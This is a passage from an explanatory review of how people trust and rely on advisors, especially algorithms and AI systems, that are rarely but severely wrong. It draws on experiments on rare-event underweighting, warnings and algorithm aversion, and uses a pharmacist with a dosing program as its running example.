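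To predict how people will treat an advisor that is rarely but severely wrong, researchers would need to know how many small errors reduce trust as much as one big one. Rossi and colleagues cite work by Muir and Moray, who argued that many small errors harm people's view of a machine more severely, and for longer, than a single big one. Diminishing sensitivity would have the same effect. If the felt size of an error is the square root of its actual size, ten errors of 6 add up to a felt error of 24.5, while one error of 60 counts as 7.7. If this also holds when errors are dangerous, a program that often gets a dose wrong by a milligram will lose more trust than one that very occasionally recommends a fatal dose.

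### Errors on tasks that look easy

The damage an error does to an advisor's reputation can also depend on the task. A financial advisor can lose more trust by adding up a column of figures wrongly than by misjudging next year's interest rates, because forecasting rates is difficult and clients expect any advisor to be able to add.

It makes sense to lose more trust in a human advisor after an error on an easy question than after an error on a hard one. Suppose that good advisors get 0.1% of easy questions and 20% of hard questions wrong, while poor advisors get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard questions wrong. A client who thinks an advisor has a 50% chance of being good should lower that to 29% after an error on a hard question, and to 1% after an error on an easy one.

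This reasoning assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for the advisor. This is often untrue of AI systems, which may fail at something simple and succeed at something most people find very hard. Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. An AI system's error on an easy question is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

People seem to judge an advisor as less accurate when it gets easy tasks wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a predictive model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible. Raux and Dreyfuss likewise found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task.

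Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use an AI tool. In their study, 577 US adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. For each one, the computer drew a random price. A participant who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people who don't mind risk do best by bidding 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. The last column shows what they would bid if they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had before:

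| Failures in ten diagrams | Average bid | 50¢ × observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | 45¢ |
| 3 | 24¢ | 35¢ |
| 5 | 21¢ | 25¢ |

More errors led to lower bids, but bids fell by only 6 cents, while a drop of 20 cents would have matched the observed success rates. Participants undervalued the tool with the best record most, bidding as if it would succeed only about half the time. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and some would have bid less to avoid risk.

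Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a reliable difference. The experiment could not rule out a small effect, perhaps as large as the 3-cent difference between bids after one failure and bids after three. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, however, participants' answers became less favourable after easy failures than after hard ones. The earlier studies measured something closer to these answers than to the bids, so errors on easy tasks may change people's opinion of a tool more than their use of it.

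In an exploratory analysis, bids did depend on difficulty among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those who had seen five easy failures bid less than those who had seen five hard ones, and 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy failures. People who know little about AI may expect the same things to be difficult for it as for a person.

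Anthis and colleagues suggest that failures on easy diagrams may not have reduced reliance on the tool because participants could see where it failed. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is odd but predictable. The researchers expect that failures with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more, and propose an experiment to test this. The pharmacist might cope with a program that always gets children's doses wrong, because she would know when to ignore it. She would find it much harder to work out when to ignore a program that gave two overdoses scattered among 100 recommendations.

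## Why experience teaches too little about rare failures

A pharmacist who has used a dosing program for months without seeing a dangerous recommendation may conclude that it is safe. If such recommendations are very rare, her experience cannot support that conclusion, because most people who use the program for that long will not see one. Even people who see an occasional failure tend to act as if failures were rarer than they are. Warnings also have less effect on people who are used to things going well.

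### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that the program recommends a fatal dose in one case out of 1,000, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of using it 200 times without a failure is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 82% of pharmacists who use it 200 times never see it fail. Another 16% see exactly one failure. If they went only by their own experience, they would put the failure rate at 1 in 200, five times the true figure. Most users would therefore be too optimistic, and a minority far too pessimistic.

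A clean record does limit how bad the program can plausibly be. To find the limit, we can ask which failure rate, p, would leave only 5% of users with a clean record after n uses:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a pharmacist has used a dosing program 100 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, or 1 in 33. She therefore cannot rule out that it is worse than a program that recommends overdoses in 2% of cases. She would need about 3,000 uses without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. The true rate may well be much lower, but she cannot tell that from her own record.

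The bound also assumes that she notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. As Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late, so a record that looks clean may include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Sharing records helps a great deal. If 50 pharmacists in a hospital each use the program 200 times, they can expect about ten failures in total, though around 41 of them will see none.

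### Described risks and experienced risks

Accepting the program's advice without checking it is a gamble that nearly always saves a little time but very occasionally leads to a large loss, while checking always takes a little time. Psychologists have studied such choices with small sums of money and found that people treat rare outcomes differently depending on how they learn about them.

In a decision from description, people read or hear the possible outcomes and their probabilities. When Kahneman and Tversky (1979) described a choice between a certain gain of 3 and an 80% chance of gaining 4, 20% of participants took the gamble. In a decision from experience, people learn the odds by trying the options. Barron and Erev (2003) put the same two options behind unmarked buttons and let participants press them hundreds of times, seeing the payoff after each press. These participants chose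 the gamble 63% of the time.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two situations directly with 100 students and six gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half could try both buttons for free, as often as they liked, before making one choice for real money. Each figure in the table comes from 25 students:

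| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
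| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The last row most resembles an advisor with rare, severe failures. Twice as many students accepted a small chance of a large loss when they learned about it from experience as when they read the odds. Experience also made students less willing to take a small chance of a large win, so it did not simply make them bolder. In every row, students who learned from experience gave the rare outcome, good or bad, less weight in their choices than those who read the odds, although the difference in the second row could be due to chance.

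People who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, which researchers call underweighting of rare events. When people read the odds instead, they usually overweight rare events, a tendency included in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

### How small samples produce underweighting

This is partly because people stop looking too soon. Hertwig's students tried the buttons a median of 15 times in total, and *Description- versus experience-based choice* reports medians between 11 and 33 for studies of this kind. Of the 25 students who could have discovered a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw that win. Across all six gambles, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds predicted. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who saw it less often than expected chose the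 option that carried it, compared with 50% of those who saw it at least as often as expected.

Those students may have been reasoning well from unrepresentative evidence. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* makes a related objection, that the two groups differed in what they knew as well as in how they learned it. But unrepresentative evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Barron and Ursino found that people still underweighted rare events after seeing every outcome an option could produce, in the right proportions.

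People may also use only a small part of the experience they have. In Hertwig's experiment, the payoffs from the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and those from the first half only 59%. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (2024), shows what follows if people recall a few past cases and choose whatever would have worked best in them. If an event has probability p, the chance that k recalled cases don't include it is (1 − p)ᵏ. This is more than half as long as

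k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

Most samples of 13 or fewer cases will not include an event that has a 5% chance of happening in each case. The same is true of samples of up to 34 cases for a program that fails 2% of the time, and up to 692 for one that fails in 1 case out of 1,000. A pharmacist may have seen thousands of recommendations from the 2% program, including dozens of overdoses. But if she goes by only the last 20, about two-thirds of the time they will include no failures and she will act as if the program never fails.

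Models that assume people rely on small samples of their experience have done best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices, but an even simpler rule fits much of the early evidence. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, proposed that people choose whichever option is more likely to give the better result on a single occasion, and found that this matched the majority's choices in Barron and Erev's experiments. Under that rule, people would never check advice from an advisor that is right 98% of the time, however terrible its errors.

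### When people know the odds and then gain experience

A pharmacist may learn from the supplier how often the program fails and then see how it performs in use. Erev describes an experiment in which participants were likewise told the odds and later saw outcomes. They chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, so the average loss was the same either way. Feedback began with the sixth choice. Participants took the gamble 49% of the time before then and 65% of the time after five rounds with feedback.

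The initial 51% is close to an even split, so this experiment is weak evidence that people overweight risks they have read about. Kahneman and Tversky's version is much stronger evidence, since 80% of their participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. But the change after feedback is striking, because the feedback told participants nothing new about the odds. About 77% of them would have seen no loss in those five rounds, and that seems to have influenced them more than the description did.

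Something similar may happen with everyday precautions. In the late 1990s, most people who bought new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable panel, which made it less attractive to thieves. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports that most of them stopped detaching the panel after two weeks. They had bought the radio with theft in mind, but by the time they stopped detaching the panel, they had gone many days without a break-in. Some may instead have stopped because detaching it was more of a nuisance than they expected, which would be a good reason.

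### The reaction to a rare event

In repeated gambles, people are often most cautious many rounds after a bad outcome rather than straight after it. Erev reports that people respond least to a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it happens, and most 11 to 16 rounds after. Researchers call this the wavy recency effect.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found the same wave in human participants. One option always paid 0, and the other paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, although it lost money on average, and they were most likely to choose it three rounds after a loss. Immediately after a loss, they were more likely to switch, regardless of which option they had just chosen. Of those who had chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the risky one after seeing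 it lose, compared with 48% after seeing it pay out.

One explanation is that people look for patterns. They remember earlier rounds that followed similar results, and do what would have worked then. Erev gives the example of the 64th round of the same gamble. If none of the last three results was a loss, a participant has about 44 similar rounds to remember. If one was a loss, there are fewer than five. A sample that small is more likely to contain no further loss, so the risky option looks better just after a loss.

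People do not always react this way. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) describes a similar experiment in which participants at first became more cautious after a loss. They took the risky option 77% of the time after a round without a loss and 56% of the time after a loss. In the second half of the experiment, the difference shrank to 81% against 74%. In either case, a reaction that lasts 15 or 20 rounds would be of little use with a program that fails once in 1,000 cases, because the pharmacist would have returned to her usual habits long before the next failure.

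### Overestimating a risk and still taking it

People can act as if a risk is negligible without believing that it is. Barron and Yechiam asked 24 students to choose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance that the next round would bring the large loss. Their estimates averaged 27%, although the loss had happened in about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so the certain loss of 3 would be much better. Yet the students gambled in 80% of the second-half rounds. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the rare loss and chose as if they underweighted it, so the contradiction did not come from averaging two different groups.

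Barron and Yechiam found a related contradiction outside the laboratory when they questioned Israeli students after two years of suicide bombings. One group reported being more cautious on the day after a deadly attack than on other days, while another group thought a further attack was less likely on such days. The students were relying on memory, but their answers suggest that caution and estimated risk can move in opposite directions even when lives are at stake. Plonsky and colleagues also mention research on workers who often neglected protective gear although they overestimated the danger.

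Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the gambling result in larger experiments and explained much of the contradiction. Most of their participants seemed to believe that the losses followed a pattern. They gambled when they thought a loss was unlikely, which was most of the time, and played safe when they thought one was due. Their estimates of the chance of a loss also swung from round to round, and because the true chance of 15% is near the bottom of the scale, there was more room to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

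When Szollosi and colleagues asked participants at the end how many rare outcomes had occurred, the average answer was about 15, fairly close to the true number of 18. Similarly, a pharmacist might correctly remember that her program recommended two overdoses last year and still accept today's recommendation, because she doesn't feel that a third is due.

When the researchers paid participants for accurate estimates as well as good choices, their estimates moved closer to the truth, but they took the gamble more often, though this increase was reliable in only one of the two experiments that tested it. Users' survey answers about how often an advisor fails may therefore be a poor guide to how often they check its advice.

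### Whether warnings and statistics help

A warning gives people information they have not gained from experience. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the timing of a warning matters. Participants chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some learned about the possible loss at the start, and others only after 50 rounds. Everyone could see what both buttons paid in each round, so once the second group had been warned, both groups had the same information.

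In the second half, people who had received the early warning chose the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those who had received the late one. These figures exclude the few participants who had seen the loss. In a further experiment, the researchers held back any losses until the end to include everyone, and the figures were 46% and 71%.

The risky button paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake. But when other participants read a full description of both buttons and had to choose one for 100 plays, only 28% chose the risky one. Even after the late warning, people took far more risk than most people seem to want when they know the facts from the start.

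An early warning helped only if people were already making decisions. When participants just watched the results for the first 50 rounds, the timing of the warning made no detectable difference, and even those warned at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. A pharmacist who hears about overdoses in training and then watches a colleague use the program safely for a month might be just as relaxed when starting to use it.

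In 1995, US regulators ordered a prominent warning on Cisapride, a drug for stomach problems. Barron and colleagues also report that use then fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among those who had taken it before. This difference fits the experiments, but patients who had taken the drug without harm also had some real evidence that it was safe for them.

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that regular statistics can backfire as a remedy, even though they show people failures they would never meet themselves. Participants repeatedly chose a button from a grid with a safe area and a risky area. A safe button nearly always lost 2 pennies, while a risky one usually lost 1 penny but had a 1-in-200 chance of losing 200. The odds stayed on the screen throughout. In every other round, some participants also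 saw a summary of what all 130 buttons in each area had just produced.

About half of those summaries would have included at least one large loss, yet participants who saw them took more risk. In a small version of the experiment that let people press any button at any time, participants who saw summaries chose the risky area 77% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Summaries also increased risk taking when Yechiam and colleagues raised the large loss to 300 pennies, which made the risky area clearly worse on average. The evidence from that experiment was weak alone but stronger when the researchers combined it with a similar one.

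The likely reason is that even a summary with a large loss showed 129 buttons on which the risky area had done better. Participants became slightly more cautious after seeing one large loss, though this could have been chance. Seeing two or more had no greater effect. A monthly report that a program made 4,995 sound recommendations and recommended five overdoses might therefore make pharmacists check less. Reporting what happened to the five patients might work better, but these experiments did not test that.

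Plonsky and colleagues suggest making the safe action the more rewarding one on most occasions. They had groups of four play a repeated game in which a reckless choice gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 otherwise. A responsible choice lost nothing as long as nobody else was reckless. Players read all the odds and still chose recklessly 91% of the time. This figure overstates how much they underweighted the loss, because once one player is reckless, the others do better by being reckless too. In another version, the researchers added a third option that usually gained 2 points but sometimes lost 19. It was never the best choice on average, but players chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%.

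The researchers then tried the idea in a nursing home. When a contact-tracing app also began to save employees a little time each day, its use more than tripled and stayed high for at least four weeks. By the same logic, pharmacists might check doses more reliably if the check also filled in a form they would otherwise complete by hand.

### From gambles to advice

Advice differs from these gambles in ways that could increase or reduce the underweighting of rare failures. Participants in most of the experiments saw every result immediately, often including the result of the option they had rejected. A pharmacist usually sees less, so her experience can be even more reassuring than theirs.

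However, someone pressing a button can't tell that the next press will bring a loss, whereas a pharmacist can often spot a badly wrong dose because it is far from her own estimate, even if she greatly underestimates how often the program fails. Looking for patterns also makes more sense with an advisor than with a random gamble, because real failures may cluster after a software update or among certain patients.

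The rare events were also much more common and much less serious than the failures that matter here. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a chance of 20% or less as rare. The warning experiments used a 1-in-1,000 risk, but the loss was only $15, and the results show how people behave when they have not seen that loss. Someone who has watched a patient die of an overdose might check every dose for years. Plonsky and colleagues note that when people sample freely before a single choice, they are sometimes more sensitive to the extreme outcomes they have seen. Underweighting may therefore better describe the many users who have never experienced a severe failure than the few who have.

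Some researchers have begun to study these questions with advice itself. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) applied the distinction between description and experience to automated warnings about phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing information such as passwords. They studied reliability in general, which covers ordinary mistakes as well as rare, severe ones.

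*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined how people respond after an AI advisor appears to make an obvious mistake. Participants estimated a probability, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their estimate. In 3,122 cases, a participant was at least 90% sure of one answer, the AI recommended the other, and the participant barely changed their estimate. In the next round, participants revised their estimates towards the AI's recommendation by only 0.7 percentage points less than they otherwise would have. This evidence is only suggestive, because many of the cases came from people who rarely revised their estimates, but it is consistent with a weak response to an isolated error.

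Statistics can improve reliance when they help people see where an advisor is better than they are. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them summaries that let them compare its performance with their own. Participants learned to ignore it on easier tasks and rely on it on harder ones. To test whether the results from gambles also apply to advisors, researchers could give people hundreds of recommendations from an advisor with rare, severe failures, tell only half the people the failure rate, and compare how often each group checks the advice.

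## When an algorithm's errors count for more than a person's

If a dosing program and a senior pharmacist recommend the same wrong dose, some experiments suggest that people would lose more trust in the program, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Other experiments suggest that people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks people were given. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it err if they must leave the decision entirely to either the algorithm or a person, but mostly do not if they can combine the advice with their own judgment.

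### Choosing the worse forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their main task, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a past student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built from data on hundreds of other students also predicted the percentile from the same facts.

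Some participants first made 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some watched the model make 15, some saw their own and the model's side by side, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, and they had to use the same source for all ten. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

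The researchers ran five studies with 2,367 people. In two of them, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model had a much bigger lead. In the last column, "saw the model win" means that the model had the smaller average error in the practice round. These shares follow from the sample sizes that Dietvorst and colleagues report:

| Study | Task | Extra error made by people | Share of those shown both who saw the model win |
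|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students, model or oneself | 15% | 68% |
| 2 | Students, model or oneself | 29% | 80% |
| 3a | Airline passengers, model or oneself | 97% | 93% |
| 3b | Airline passengers, model or oneself | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | Students, model or another participant | 15% | 67% |

In Study 2, everyone saw both the model and the person make forecasts. In the other four studies, participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person, although those errors were larger. Even participants who saw the model outperform the person were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. This last difference could have been due to chance in Study 3a, but it was clear in Study 3b, which repeated the experiment with 1,036 people.

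Rough estimates from the published test statistics suggest that seeing both forecasters lowered the share of participants choosing the model by about 40 percentage points in Study 1, 25 in Study 4 and 15 in the airline studies. The effect was smallest where the model's lead was largest, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Some loss of confidence was justified. In Study 1, the control group thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so 18% of the time. People who had watched it make forecasts estimated 28%, which was still too high. It is harder to explain why those who had seen both forecasters abandoned the model. On average, they still expected it to come within five percentiles 37% of the time, compared with 32% for themselves. When people were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

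This model was very different from an advisor that is nearly always right. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw it fail repeatedly. Someone who watches 15 recommendations from a program that fails 2% of the time has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see, or whose predictions are nearly perfect.

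### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran judge-advisor experiments. Everyone doing the same task received advice of the same quality, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In most of the experiments, the advice was an average of many earlier participants' answers. Both labels were therefore true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. Participants gave the advice these average weights:

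| Task | Labelled as an algorithm's | Labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom someone would find attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing weight again, with new participants | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues call this pattern algorithm appreciation. After seeing the materials for the attraction task, 119 other researchers predicted, on average, that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants gave it 0.12 less.

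Participants did not find out how accurate either source was, so these results describe trust before people have seen either source make an error. Logg and colleagues point out that this removes much of the apparent contradiction with the 2015 studies. People in those studies who had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent.

People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let participants choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, without showing them any record of past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than a stranger.

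Expertise further reduced people's appreciation of algorithms. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 laypeople made forecasts, including the chance that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received algorithmic advice. A pharmacist judging a dose is more like these professionals than like a student guessing a stranger's weight. However, the professionals differed from the laypeople in ways other than expertise; for example, nearly all of them were men.

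People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Based on accuracy, the weights should have been about 0.5 for one person's advice and nearly 1 for the average of 314 people's estimates. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by more (0.66) than the person's (0.26).

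### Expecting perfection

Researchers have offered two nearly opposite explanations for algorithm aversion, both based on a desire for perfect answers. Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people accept that algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect, so they choose a person in the hope of a flawless answer. Other researchers think people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and are shocked by any error.

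Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence against Einhorn's version. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. So they did not think their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect, unlike participants in the later studies by Dietvorst and Bharti. Seeing the model err also reduced its appeal among people who thought it was more likely than they were to be perfect. Of these people, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

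High expectations of algorithms are a better explanation, and they can make a harsher reaction to an algorithm's error quite rational. In the earlier example, the pharmacist thought that good programs were wrong 2% of the time and poor ones 30%. Suppose she expects good colleagues to be wrong 10% of the time and poor ones 30%, and gives a new program and a new colleague each a 50% chance of being good. If each then makes one mistake, her opinions should change like this:

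| | Program | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before the mistake | 84% | 80% |
| Chance of being good after the mistake | 6% | 25% |
| Expected accuracy after the mistake | 72% | 75% |

She preferred the program at first but should now prefer the colleague, even though both made the same mistake. She thinks good programs hardly ever make mistakes, so an error is stronger evidence against the program than against the colleague.

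If the program had a long good record, the pharmacist would keep relying on it after one mistake. If she were 99% sure beforehand that it was good, she would still expect it to be right 94% of the time after the mistake, more often than even a good colleague. High expectations can therefore explain why people give up on a new program after an early error, but not why they would abandon one that had been reliable for years.

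They also can't fully explain the behaviour of people who watched the model beat them over 10 or 15 predictions and so had evidence about both forecasters. The estimates of perfect answers are puzzling too. People who had seen the model perform expected about half as many perfect answers from it as the control group did, 15 instead of 30. People who had seen their own performance also expected about half as many from themselves, 8 instead of 17. Yet participants' ratings of general confidence fell for the model and hardly at all for themselves.

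### Believing that algorithms cannot learn

A mistake matters less if the advisor will not repeat it. A colleague who prescribes a tenfold overdose will probably remember it for the rest of her career, but a program may make the same mistake with the next similar patient. Participants in the 2015 studies believed that the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

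Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether this belief causes the aversion. In one of their seven studies, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 versus 4.6). The results were consistent with beliefs about learning causing the difference in trust, but people may also assume that an advisor they already trust can learn.

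The researchers therefore changed what participants knew about learning. Some read that the advisor had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year. This history raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0, the same level as trust in the psychologist, which did not change. In a further study, 300 people chose between an algorithm and a psychologist about whose record they knew nothing. An accurate choice would supposedly enter them in a lottery for a $1 bonus:

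| What participants knew about the algorithm | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 51% |
| It had improved to 80% | 66% |

One objection is that participants may have chosen the improving algorithm simply because it looked more accurate, without caring that it had improved. If it was right 70% of the time over its first six months and 80% over its first year, and it handled cases at a steady rate, it must have been right about 90% of the time in the last six months.

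Another study largely avoids this problem. Participants said whether they would prefer an algorithm or an art curator to select a picture for them. In one version, 65% of the algorithm's earlier selections had sold over two years. In the other, the figure had risen from 55% to 60% and then 65%, so the improving algorithm had the worse overall record and was no better at the end. Preference for it was still higher, at 48 instead of 41 on a scale where 50 meant no preference. Changing the algorithm's name also made people more likely to choose it. When Reich and colleagues asked people whether they or an algorithm should estimate the quality of an artwork, 44% chose the algorithm when it was called an "algorithm" and 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm".

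The 51% in the table doesn't fit well with the idea that errors drive people away from algorithms. Participants who learned that the algorithm was wrong one time in five were almost twice as likely to choose it as those who knew nothing about it. The informed participants read a success rate but did not watch the errors happen, and those with no information may have expected a rate below 80%.

If a program will recommend the same wrong dose for every patient of a certain kind, the pharmacist has good reason to distrust it for those patients until someone corrects it. She would be wrong to assume that nobody can correct it. But a program could improve from 60% to 98% correct and still be just as likely to recommend a fatal dose.

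### Keeping some control

People may also dislike being bound by an algorithm's answer when they suspect it is wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, gave participants a model that predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Others could change the model's forecasts within limits if they chose to use it. A second study used the airline task. These are the shares choosing the model:

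| Changes allowed | Study 1 (students) | Study 2 (airlines) | Study 3 (students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | – | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles or ranks on each forecast | – | 75% | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | – | – | 68% |

Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could change them by up to ten, even though two percentiles can do very little about a model that misses by 17.5. Participants apparently wanted some say in the answer more than the power to correct large errors. In Study 3, people who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only five on average.

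Control also made people more tolerant of errors. In a fourth study, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off they had been. Those who had to use the model's answers unchanged became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, while those who could adjust the answers did not, although their forecasts were no more accurate. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. The model's unchanged answers were chosen by 30% of the people who had been able to adjust them, compared with 12% of those who had not.

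Small adjustments would not fix a severe error. If the pharmacist could change each recommended dose by at most 10%, she could lower a 500-milligram recommendation only to 450. She needs to be able to reject it outright, but that kind of freedom had mixed results in these studies. In the airline task, people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts did no better overall than people who could change none, partly because they made large changes that hurt their accuracy. Professionals may use the freedom better. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts tended to help and their small ones did not.

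### Choosing an advisor or weighing its advice

The 2018 studies may also help explain why algorithms do so well in judge-advisor experiments. In Study 1, only 32% of participants agreed to use the model when they could not change its answers. Another group saw the same model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked. Their final forecasts were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with 19 for people who had not seen the model's forecasts. In the airline task, the gaps were 2.6 and 7.9 ranks. Seeing the model's answers more than halved the gap in both tasks, even though most people would not commit to using the model.

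The same person can count as averse to algorithms in one design and appreciative of them in the other. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's advice a weight of 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation. But when the algorithm advises them, they still give the remaining 0.55 to their own estimate, so they might well reject the algorithm if they had to choose between it and themselves.

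In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) tested whether differences in study design explain a conflict in forecasting research. When people predicted an outcome from several facts, as in the admissions task, they preferred algorithms before feedback and human judgment afterwards. Researchers found the opposite in time-series tasks, where people extend a sequence of past figures such as monthly sales. However, participants in the first kind of study had chosen a source, while researchers using time series had measured how much advice participants took. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose a source in a time-series task, the conflict disappeared. In another experiment, telling people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback.

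The most direct challenge to algorithm aversion comes from a judge-advisor experiment designed to produce it. Schultze and Darrah (2025), in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, observe that most studies of this kind find either appreciation or no difference, and that the few reports of aversion have methodological problems. They add that aversion may be missing because few of these experiments gave participants enough information to discover that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which in theory is what turns people against it. They therefore set up their experiment to favour aversion and preregistered the plan, but participants showed appreciation.

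*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, which may include the earlier one. Participants saw from feedback that the algorithm was good but not perfect, and then received identical advice under different labels. They discounted it less when they believed it came from an algorithm. The researchers had hoped to show that mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion, but participants showed no aversion and gave mixed advice no more weight than purely algorithmic advice.

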